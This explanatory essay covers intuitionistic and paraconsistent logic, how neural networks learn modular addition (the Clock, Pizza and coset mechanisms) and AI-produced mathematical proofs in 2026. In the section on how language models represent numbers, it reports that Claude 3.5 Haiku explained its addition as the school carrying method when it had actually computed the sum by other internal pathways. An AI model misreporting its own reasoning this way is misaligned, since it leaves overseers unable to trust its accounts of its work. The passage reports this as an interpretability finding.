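Intuitionists can also prove the theorem more easily with a different example. Let b be the exponent for which 2 to the power b is 9. Then √2 to the power b is the square root of 9, which is 3. If b were a fraction p/q, then 2 to the power p would equal 9 to the power q, which is impossible because the first is even and the second is odd. So b is irrational, and intuitionists can accept the theorem while rejecting the first proof.

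### A dictionary between two logics

Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently found in 1933 that intuitionists can accept a version of every theorem of classical arithmetic. Their translation replaces "A or B" with "A and B are not both false", and "some number has the property" with "not every number lacks it". It leaves equations, "and", "not", "if" and "every" unchanged.

The translation turns "Antihydra stops or does not stop" into "'Antihydra stops' and 'Antihydra does not stop' are not both false." An intuitionist can accept this without knowing anything about Antihydra, because it would be a contradiction for both to be false. To prove the general result, one shows that every classical axiom translates into an intuitionistic theorem and that every step in a classical proof is still correct after translation. Anyone can then convert a whole proof line by line.

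Because equations do not change in translation, the two sides can prove exactly the same sums from Peano's axioms. They also agree about claims such as Fermat's last theorem, which use only "every", "not" and equations. Intuitionistic arithmetic is no safer from contradiction, because a classical proof that 0 = 1 would translate into an intuitionistic one. In 1978 Harvey Friedman gave a short proof that if classical arithmetic can show that a program stops for every number we give it, so can intuitionistic arithmetic. Given Tennenbaum's theorem, two species need this sort of agreement to have the same numbers.

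So if classical and intuitionistic civilizations exchanged arithmetic textbooks, the classical readers would find nothing false. The intuitionistic readers would find many claims that went beyond the evidence, but could repair them all with one rule. The two civilizations might take a long time to notice the difference. Freudenthal taught words by example, and any lesson on "or" that used sums the recipient could check would fit both logics.

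Agreement is harder to reach higher on the ladder. Brouwer argued that every function with a value for each real number between 0 and 1 is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. Classical mathematicians think this is plainly false, since a function can be 0 below one-half and 1 from there on. But to work out this function's value for a number that begins 0.49999, we need to know whether the 9s go on forever, and we might never find out. Brouwer would therefore say that the rule does not give a value for every number. Quine's diagnosis is persuasive here, because the two sides mean different things by "function".

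Other logics tolerate contradictions. In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything: if A is true, then "A or B" is true, and if A is also false, B must be true, whatever B is. Logics that block the last step are called *paraconsistent*. The philosopher Graham Priest has studied models of arithmetic for such a logic, and one of them resembles the system that Minsky thought useless, in which 139 and 145 are the same number. In Priest's version, every truth of ordinary arithmetic remains true. "139 = 145" is both true and false, while "2 + 2 = 5" is only false. Minsky's subtraction, which turned 139 = 145 into 0 = 6, no longer works, because in this logic "P" and "if P then Q" do not guarantee Q. (Priest and others usually add another kind of "if" that does allow this inference.) A civilization with this arithmetic would accept all our arithmetical truths, along with some statements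 we reject.

### Rules that nobody can teach

Reasoners could hardly do without some rule for inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". In lectures in 1974, Saul Kripke argued that nobody could acquire the most basic rules by being told them. He was arguing against Quine and Putnam's view that we could replace our logic as we replace a physical theory.

Kripke imagined someone who does not see that if all ravens are black, then this raven is black. Telling him that every universal statement implies each of its instances would not help, because that is itself a universal statement, and to apply it to ravens he would have to make the kind of inference he cannot make. *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* defines adopting a principle as accepting it and then, because of that acceptance, coming to infer in accordance with it. By this definition, Kripke's man cannot adopt the principle,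 even though he can accept it.

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think the argument is hasty, because people can follow a rule without inferring anything from it. A tennis player who has decided to come to the net after every first serve doesn't work out at each point what his policy requires. If every inference needed another inference to authorize it, nobody could finish one.

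They offer a different argument. Suppose that Harry understands "all" well enough to say that all the biscuits on a tray are chocolate, but never draws conclusions about a particular biscuit. To state the rule for drawing such conclusions, we have to use "all" or something equivalent, which he will understand in his own limited way. Reading the statement might happen to prompt him to start making the inference, but he would not have learned the rule from the statement's meaning.

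Neither argument rules out that a mind is born with basic rules or picks them up through practice, or that logic can change. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that anyone who already has some basic reasoning skills can revise their logic rationally. The arguments do imply that Freudenthal could not have taught aliens to reason with his examples of "implies". He could only have given them a sign for something they already did. A species that had built a radio telescope would presumably have long been drawing conclusions about particular cases.

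### Logic in machines

Excluded middle looks easier to adopt, because an intuitionist who accepts it as an axiom already knows how to apply a general statement to a particular case. Users of Lean do something like this every day. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its core is constructive, so a proof of "A or B" must contain a proof of A or a proof of B, and a proof that something exists must contain an example.

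Most mathematicians who use Lean want classical logic, so its standard library includes an axiom of choice, which supplies a member of any collection that is not empty without giving a way to find it. Together with two other standard axioms, this implies excluded middle. A user can then define a number that is 1 if Antihydra stops and 0 if it does not. Lean accepts the definition but requires the label "noncomputable", because it has no instructions for computing the number. One command lists the axioms behind any theorem, so a classical mathematician and an intuitionist can use the same checker and see which theorems rely on axioms that only one of them accepts.

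Boghossian and Wright's second argument still has some force here. An intuitionist who reads the new axiom with her own "or" will take it to mean that there is a method for settling every question, and no program can do that. She can use the axiom as a rule for writing proofs without coming to believe it.

All these logics describe what follows from what, but no real mind can work out everything that follows from its beliefs. Ordinary probability theory gives logically equivalent statements the same probability, so an ideal reasoner is never unsure about a calculation. A real reasoner might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that some very distant digit of π is 7, although the digit is fixed. *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement of arithmetic and improves them as it computes.

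Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain the idea using a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probabilities are the prices at which it will buy and sell. If the reasoner priced "this digit is 7" at 50 cents for one digit after another, a trader could sell it a share each time and make about 40 cents per share on average as the digits became known, so the trader's total profit would grow without limit. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast, and that risks only a limited sum, can make unlimited profits by trading with it.

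Such a reasoner often learns to predict patterns among truths long before it can prove them. On any given day its prices may violate classical logic, because it may not have noticed that two statements are equivalent. But the shares pay out by classical rules, so traders could exploit any lasting violation, and the prices approach consistency over time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task, so we can't use it to predict how logical a mind of a given size should be by a given date.

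Language models learn their habits of inference from enormous amounts of human text, and they have picked up human faults too. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 56% of valid arguments when it was not. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" sounds right but is invalid, while "All mammals can walk, whales are mammals, so whales can walk" sounds wrong but is valid. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews several studies in which language models made the same kind of mistake, both in arguments like these and in ones built from "if", "and" and "or".

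Newer systems do much better. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a contest in which systems judged whether such arguments were valid. The organizers measured a "content effect", based on how much a system's accuracy varied between valid and invalid arguments and between plausible and implausible ones. They divided the system's overall accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so a system that considered only logical form would keep its full score. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a content effect of 3.39 for a group of language models on 960 arguments, and 2.85 when a conventional logic program was also used on some of them. The corresponding scores were 39.12 and 41.88, which implies that the language models alone were right about 97% of the time.

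These systems were designed for one narrow test, so their results are weak evidence of how well language models reason in general. But in the mistakes that remain, the models, like the people in Evans's experiment, were sometimes swayed by whether a conclusion was familiar. This does not look like the madness Frege described, because the models did not consistently follow a rival law.

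## Do neural networks that learn the same arithmetic compute it the same way?

Language models learn how to reason from human text, so their agreement with us proves little. Much smaller networks are a cleaner test of convergence, because researchers can train one only on sums, starting from random weights, and then examine how it computes its answers. If several networks with different starting weights end up using the same method, they did not copy it from one another.

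The usual task is modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. On a 13-hour clock marked 0 to 12, 8 + 6 is 14, which wraps round to 1. A neural network is a long calculation with thousands of adjustable numbers, and training gradually moves those numbers toward values that give correct answers. The network receives each hour as an arbitrary label, so nothing in its input shows that 8 comes after 7. It has to learn any order among the hours from the sums.

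In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that they had trained to add on a clock with 113 hours. It was a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, and it was trained on only 30% of the possible sums. At first it only memorized them. Much later in training it began to get the other 70% right too, which it could not have done from memory.

### The Clock and the Pizza

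Nanda's team found that the network had placed the hours on a circle and was adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Clock. For 8 + 6 on a clock with 13 hours, it works like this:

1. Each hour takes up 360° ÷ 13, or about 27.7°, so 8 goes at 221.5° and 6 at 166.2°.
2. The two angles add up to 387.7°, which is a full turn and another 27.7°.
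3. The hour at 27.7° is 1, so the answer is 1.

Because the network has no direct way to handle an angle, it stores each point as a pair of coordinates, (−0.75, −0.66) for 8 and (−0.97, 0.24) for 6. A formula from school trigonometry gives the first coordinate of the combined angle as the product of the two first coordinates minus the product of the two second ones. Here that is 0.73 + 0.16 = 0.89, the first coordinate of the point for 1. A similar formula gives the second coordinate. Both formulas multiply part of one input by part of the other, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each input gets.

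*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the Clock with a slide rule, which adds by laying lengths along a line. On a line, 14 would lie past the last hour, and the network would need another step to bring it back to 1. The Clock doesn't need this step because 14 and 1 are the same point on its circle.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks whose attention always gave both inputs equal weight, which made multiplying harder. These networks also put the hours on a circle, but then used a method that the researchers named the Pizza:

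1. The points for 8 and 6 go at 221.5° and 166.2°, as before.
2. The network averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, at 193.8°.
3. It reads off the answer from the direction of that point.

The third step works because all pairs with the same answer have averages on one line through the center. For example, 0 + 1 also equals 1, and the average of those two points lies at 13.8°, opposite 193.8°. Each of the 13 answers has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. The method needs only addition and absolute values, which even very simple networks can calculate.

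Unlike the Clock, the Pizza is less reliable when the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle. The points for 8 and 6 are close together, so their average lies 0.89 of the way from the center to the edge. The sum 4 + 10 is also 1, but those points are almost opposite, so their average lies only 0.12 of the way out. The slices are narrow there, and a small error can put the point in the wrong one. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both averages fall on the center, even though the first sum is 8 and the second is 10.

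Networks avoid this problem by using several circles at once. On a second circle, each hour might move the point round by two steps instead of one. Then 4 goes to position 8, and 10 goes to position 20, which is the same as position 7. The points that were almost opposite are now neighbors, and their average lies 0.97 of the way from the center to the edge. Researchers call the number of steps per hour the circle's *frequency*.

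Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting circles from a Pizza network trained to add on a 59-hour clock. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left and 91.4% with three. A Clock network with three circles got them all right.

The method a network learned depended on details of its design. As the researchers gradually changed attention from fixed to fully adjustable, the networks switched at some point from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched only when attention was more adjustable. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods.

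Other networks used neither method. By a strict measure, only about a third of the single-layer transformers in the study arranged the hours in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some networks put the hours along a line or a looping curve, and the researchers did not work out how these networks added. But *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The strict measure may explain part of the difference, but a reader who knew only the best-studied networks would expect more agreement than there is.

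Max Tegmark, one of Zhong's co-authors, expects every civilization that explores mathematics to find the same main structures. The paper concludes that networks do not inevitably discover the familiar method. These claims are compatible because both kinds of network get the same sums right, and Tegmark's claim is about the structures, not how anyone calculates with them.

### One method for every group?

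The hours on a clock form a group, and so do the shuffles of a pack of cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm by which networks could learn any finite group. It represents each member of the group by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combination. For the hours on a clock, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm amounts to the Clock. Chughtai and colleagues reported that networks consistently learned this algorithm. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and which ones a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. They called the evidence for universality mixed.

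Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with shuffles of five and six cards but reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, with one trivial exception. Instead, the networks seemed to track where particular cards went.

Suppose that we want to know whether the top card of five ends up at the bottom. If the first shuffle moves it to third place, it reaches the bottom only if the second shuffle moves the card in third place to the bottom. Some neurons in the networks check this by addition. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it puts the top card. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which place it takes the bottom card from. The two contributions cancel when the places match, and only then. There are 25 questions of this kind, one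 for each card and final place, and the answers together identify the shuffle. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles that put a given card in a given place a *coset*, so Stander and colleagues call these mechanisms coset circuits. (The networks also used cosets of other kinds.)

Most of the earlier evidence fits both explanations, because sorting shuffles by where a card goes leaves traces in the network that look like the matrices, even if the network never multiplies any. To decide between the two, Stander and colleagues altered the networks. When they reversed the sign of one shuffle's contributions, accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to 0%. When they reversed the signs of both shuffles' contributions, it stayed at 100%, as it should if all that matters is whether the contributions cancel. They also replaced the function that neurons apply to their totals with the absolute value, and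 the networks' errors became smaller, which the matrix theory does not predict.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

By 2024, networks seemed to have at least two methods for clock arithmetic and another for shuffles. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that these are all versions of one method, related to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result.

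The theorem lets us replace one sum on a large clock with sums on smaller ones. Take 45 + 56 on a 91-hour clock. Since 91 is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common factor, we can use a 7-hour clock and a 13-hour clock. On the first, 45 falls on 3 and 56 on 0, so the sum is 3. On the second, 45 falls on 6 and 56 on 4, so the sum is 10. The only number from 0 to 90 that falls on 3 on the 7-hour clock and 10 on the 13-hour clock is 10. Adding directly gives the same answer, since 45 + 56 is 101, which is 10 past 91.

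This does not work directly for a clock with 13, 59 or 113 hours, because these numbers are prime. But each circle in a network still roughly narrows down the answer. Consider 8 + 6 on the 13-hour clock again, where the answer is 1, with three circles that use one, two and five steps per hour. The hours nearest to 1 are 0 and 2 on the first circle, 7 and 8 on the second, and 6 and 9 on the third. A neuron that responds to the neighborhood of 1 on the first circle responds similarly to 0, 1 and 2, but 1 is the only hour in all three neighborhoods. McCracken and colleagues call such a neighborhood an approximate coset. An exact coset, such as all the hours that are 3 on the 7-hour clock, is a special case.

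The researchers proved that, if the neurons respond in smooth waves, the number of circles a network needs for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. Going from 100 hours to 1,000 takes about as many extra circles as going from 1,000 to 10,000. When they trained networks on clocks of many sizes, the number of circles closely followed a logarithmic curve. The exception was networks with a single hidden layer and no adjustable stage for turning labels into points, which used every possible frequency (29 of them for 59 hours). Adding such a stage, or another layer, sharply reduced the number, and the researchers don't know why.

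The logarithmic count is the best evidence for the theory, because it could have come out differently. The claim that neurons respond to approximate cosets is weaker, since any neuron with a wave-shaped response fits the definition, as the researchers acknowledge in their proof. The experiments do show that wave-shaped responses are common. In many of the networks, the researchers could replace the neurons' responses with simple waves without losing accuracy. The extension to all groups is still a conjecture, based on clocks and on Stander's work with shuffles.

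Several of the same researchers then re-examined the Clock and the Pizza. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of trained networks, looking at all the neurons with the same frequency together instead of one at a time. In both designs, the first layer of neurons received something very close to the average of two points, which is the Pizza's second step. This was true even of a Clock network they downloaded from Zhong's team. Its neurons also responded most strongly when the two inputs were close together, which Zhong's team had considered the mark of a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja's team concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice."

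Not everyone has adopted this view. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) still describes the standard network as a Clock. Researchers can inspect every number inside this tiny network, a more thorough view than they would have of an alien's brain. They still disagree about what it does, three years after two papers explained how it adds.

### How language models represent numbers

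Language models also represent numbers with repeating patterns, but for a different reason. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how a range of systems represent the numbers from 0 to 999. Each system stores a number as a long list of values. The researchers used Fourier analysis to measure how strongly these values repeat at each interval, or *period*. A pattern with a period of 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27.

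Every system tested had strong patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, including large transformers from several companies, language models of other designs, and older programs that only record which words occur near one another. Even a count of how often each number appears in the training text had the same periods, presumably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 200 more often than 53 or 207.

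A network's stored values can contain a pattern that is of no use. Fu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to work out a number's last digit, its remainder after division by 10, from these values alone. For a transformer they had trained themselves, the classifier was right about 87% of the time, a score of 85 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect). For an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, the classifier did no better than chance, although the LSTM had an even stronger pattern with a period of 10.

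This happens because Fourier analysis detects differences between averages. The average values for numbers that end in 3 may differ clearly from those for numbers that end in 4, even though the values for individual numbers are so scattered that the two groups overlap almost completely. The LSTM failed because of its design. When the researchers added connections that let information skip past layers, it also learned to separate the groups.

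They also changed the training text to see where the patterns came from. In one version, they replaced each number with another drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared. The periods were just as strong, but the classifier's score fell to chance. In another, they kept sequences of numbers intact but moved them into unrelated passages, and the score fell from 85 to 29. So the transformer had learned to group numbers partly from the words around them. For remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, the score was near chance even with the original text.

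People who write in base 10 have reasons to care about last digits and round numbers, but not about remainders on division by 7. To test the role of notation, Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on sums, in different bases. In base 10 the networks grouped numbers by their remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 by their remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 they didn't group numbers this way. The researchers point out that 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of smaller numbers with no common factor. If that explains the difference, a network that learned arithmetic from a twelve-fingered civilization using base 12 should group numbers by their remainders on division by 3, 4 and 12.

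The way the notation split up numbers also mattered. When numbers had up to nine digits, the network received them in blocks of three, so each block of the answer was a sum on a clock with 1,000 hours. All of these networks developed the same periods. When numbers had at most three digits, each was a single block and nothing wrapped round. The patterns then differed with the training method and the random starting values, and one run never learned to add new pairs.

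These patterns do help trained language models add. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that such models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a line that tracks overall size, and add by manipulating the helix for each number to get the helix for the answer. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

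### The same at which level?

McCracken and colleagues think much of the dispute came from researchers comparing networks at different levels. They refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry it out. For example, two programs might search a maze in the same order but store their lists of unexplored corridors in different forms.

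All the successful networks solve the same problem, but whether they solve it the same way depends on how closely we describe them. The Clock multiplies and the Pizza averages, so Zhong and colleagues are right to call their procedures different. McCracken and colleagues are also right that the two are the same when described more loosely, as combining rough clues from a few circles. In finer detail, even two Pizza networks usually differ, because they have different frequencies. Minsky expected simple processes with similar results to be identical, and these networks support him only at the looser levels of description.

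If "the same method" covered any way of getting the right sum, all successful networks would share it by definition, so a useful description must allow for some successful network that doesn't fit it. The networks that put the hours on a line may be an example, unless closer study shows that they too combine rough clues.

These networks are also less independent than their random starting values suggest. Engineers chose their designs, training method and task, and marked every answer. Fu and colleagues compare their results to the separate evolution of eyes in octopuses and vertebrates, but the systems they studied learned from similar text written in the same notation.

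Two minds that use the same method may still be unable to match up their numbers. Riemenschneider and Frank trained a single transformer to do arithmetic on a 113-hour clock in two "languages", each with its own symbols for the hours. The network stored the answers for both languages in nearly the same part of its internal space. But its representations of the two symbols for the same hour had an average similarity of only 0.015, on a scale where 1 means identical.

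Modular addition alone does not determine which hour is which. On the 13-hour clock, doubling every hour turns 8 + 6 = 1 into 3 + 12 = 2, which is also correct, and every other correct sum stays correct too. A clock with 113 hours has 12,656 such relabelings, counting the one that changes nothing. When the researchers also taught the network to pick the larger of two numbers, only one matching was possible, and the similarity rose to 0.843.

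Ordinary addition does not have this problem, because two civilizations that exchanged complete tables of sums could match them in only one way. Doubling every number, for example, turns 8 + 6 = 14 into 16 + 12 = 28, which is true, but it leaves the odd numbers in the other table without a match.

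## Is mathematics produced by AI still recognizably human?

The networks in those experiments learned only to add. By late 2026, far larger networks, trained on the mathematical writing available online, had settled questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. We can now compare their mathematics with ours, although they learned from ours.

### What the systems have proved

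In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 10,000 points with one-unit spacing has 19,800 such pairs, or about two per point. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit instead, most points have twelve others exactly one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could have many more pairs than grids like these, so the number of pairs per point would always grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

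In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong. According to *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026), the model used algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers, to construct arrangements in which the pairs per point do grow like a fixed power of n. Human mathematicians then checked the argument and presented it in a form others could follow.

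The next result was much harder to read. On September 8, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's proof shows that it can. Gamburd reports in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) that about ten thousand software agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It is 166 pages long and comes with a computer-checkable version in Lean of 616,000 lines. When Gamburd wrote, shortly afterward, nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all.

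A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a computer has checked one proof, but people still need to check the other, which is in the 166-page paper.

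On October 6, the day Hansen's study appeared, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. Many have Lean proofs, and the company warned that the others could contain errors. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that many of the recent results are correct.

On October 26 OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem by putting Yang–Mills theory on a firm mathematical footing. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said on November 10 that they were satisfied. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

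On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and by the next day independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers, which accepted every step.

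Lean certifies only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone must confirm that this statement matches the real problem. That should be quick compared with reading the proof, but five days after the announcement, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) reported that nobody outside the team had yet said they had done it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a stronger Navier–Stokes result on November 20, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside the team had checked it.

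### Euclid's propositions, proved again

Few of these new proofs have a human counterpart to compare them with. Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek textbook from about 300 BC, allows a more controlled comparison. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (November 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in the *Elements* again. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the full set three times, while Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each did so once. For each proposition, a fresh copy of the model received the statement and a list of what it could use: Euclid's definitions, his postulates, his "common notions" (such as that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other) and all earlier propositions. It wrote a proof and listed everything it had cited. The researchers compared these lists with the citations in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

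The overlap between two proofs is the number of items both cite divided by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites four items and the other cites five, with three in common, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. The average overlap was 0.68 between two Opus runs and 0.37 between an Opus run and Euclid. Definitions, common notions and postulates made up about 40% of Opus's citations and nearly half of GPT-6 Astra's, compared with 13% of Euclid's. The models' proofs were also longer, averaging 568 words for Opus, 702 for Fable and 375 for Astra, compared with 314 for Euclid.

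These figures probably make the models look more foreign than they are. The 0.68 comes from comparing a model with itself, and Euclid is the only human in the comparison, so we don't know how much two human geometers would overlap. Euclid also leaves some common notions unstated, whereas the models had to list everything they used. In about 68% of propositions, Opus followed Euclid's line of argument and differed only in how detailed its citations were.

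Genuinely different routes were less common. An AI judge, whose work two of the researchers partly checked, found them in 34 propositions for Fable, 161 for Astra and between 119 and 138 for Opus. For Opus, the share of propositions with a different route rose from 10% where Euclid's proofs were shortest to 69% where they were longest.

The model and Euclid cited nothing in common in their proofs of Proposition 5.18, which says that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. For example, 2 is to 1 as 6 is to 3, so 3 is to 1 as 9 is to 3. Euclid argues by contradiction from three earlier propositions. The model used his definition of equal ratios. Under that definition, a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, comparing m × a with n × b gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing m × c with n × d.

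A direct proof from this definition takes only two cases. We have to compare m × (a + b) with n × b. If m is at least as large as n, m × (a + b) is greater, and the same is true for c and d. If m is smaller than n, we can subtract m × b from both sides and compare m × a with (n − m) × b. By assumption, c and d give the same result.

A human could easily have written this proof, and might have preferred it to Euclid's, because commentators have long complained that Euclid assumes the existence of a quantity he has not shown to exist.

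Li and colleagues call the models' habit "building from the ground up". Astra hardly changed when they told it to prefer established propositions. They suggest that people prove theorems partly to save effort later, while a model that receives every permitted item in one list has no particular reason to choose the most advanced. This complicates the argument that all minds with limited resources will organize mathematics as we do, because a mind that can do each step with little effort has less need for theorems that combine many steps.

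### Shared truths, borrowed questions

AI systems and humans clearly share mathematical truths. Nobody treated the unit distance result, which refuted Erdős's conjecture, as true only for machines. They also largely agree about what counts as a mistake. Opus made 26 confirmed errors in its three runs through Euclid and repaired them all after the researchers told it what had gone wrong. In three other cases, the AI judge marked a proof as wrong because it omitted something in Heath's text, but the human experts sided with Opus because the proposition had not asked for the missing part.

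AI's methods are partly the same as those of human mathematicians. Gamburd traces OpenAI's strategy for Navier–Stokes to a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed by hand. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. The mathematician Timothy Gowers surveyed AI's successes up to August and found that most were counterexamples. He credited them to wide knowledge and a willingness to explore paths that humans would have thought unpromising.

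The clearest difference is length. Someone reading Alpöge's proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to finish it. Human mathematicians have written long proofs too, but usually organize them so that a colleague can understand the plan without reading every line.

Humans chose nearly all the famous questions. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, the Clay Institute chose its seven problems, and Alpöge selected the approach that he and Claude took. Moradifam argues that deciding what is worth asking remains a human task. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be better than humans at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as proving theorems. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. Even if Tsimerman is right about the future, solving Erdős's problem does not show that a system would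 have posed it.

### Has AI contributed a concept?

The best candidate for a mathematical idea produced by AI may come from the study of knots. In 2021 researchers trained a neural network to predict one property of a knot, a whole number that mathematicians calculate algebraically, from measurements of the geometry of the space around the knot. The network predicted well, which suggested an unknown connection between that number and the geometry. The mathematicians checked which measurements the network relied on, used them to define a new quantity, the "natural slope", and proved a theorem about it.

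In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. (2026) argues that current AI systems search with a fixed stock of concepts and cannot create a new one while working on a problem. The paper uses the example of trying to cover a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two diagonally opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. One could try arrangements for a very long time and learn little from each failure. But each domino covers one light square and one dark one, and the missing corners have the same color, so the dominoes can't cover the remaining 30 squares of one color and 32 of the other. Color is not part of the original question, so the solver has to introduce it.

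The biggest proofs of 2026 make that claim harder to defend. In March, Terence Tao, one of the most prominent living mathematicians, said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If that expectation is right and Alpöge's proof is correct, its 17 million lines may contain such an idea or connection that deserves a name, though mathematicians have only begun to look for it.

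Klainerman compares two nineteenth-century achievements. Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained which equations such formulas can solve. He did this by studying the symmetries of their solutions, an idea that transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has not shown that it can do what Galois did. Language models learn from finished texts, which leave out how an idea first formed. His description of the record so far is fair, but it does not set machines apart from humans, because Abel was human too and most human mathematicians never introduce a concept that others adopt.

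AI systems might also have concepts that we cannot grasp. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, distinguish these from ideas that people were unlikely to think of. They argue that a network's internal states, if we treat them as continuous, have more possible properties than any language has finite descriptions. This is also true of brains, so it shows only that indescribable concepts are possible. They leave whether any trained model uses one as a question for experiments.

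### Proofs that nobody understands

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published a letter warning that the aims of AI companies and of mathematicians had become "severely misaligned". Tao signed it, although he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). The signatories called problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and feared that mass-producing verdicts of true or false could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. According to El Espectador's *La carta con la que reconocidos matemáticos advierten sobre los riesgos*, the letter also argues that mathematicians set problems for students mainly to develop their skills, and that spreading ideas through conversation and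 careful writing takes time. It objects that companies often announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work.

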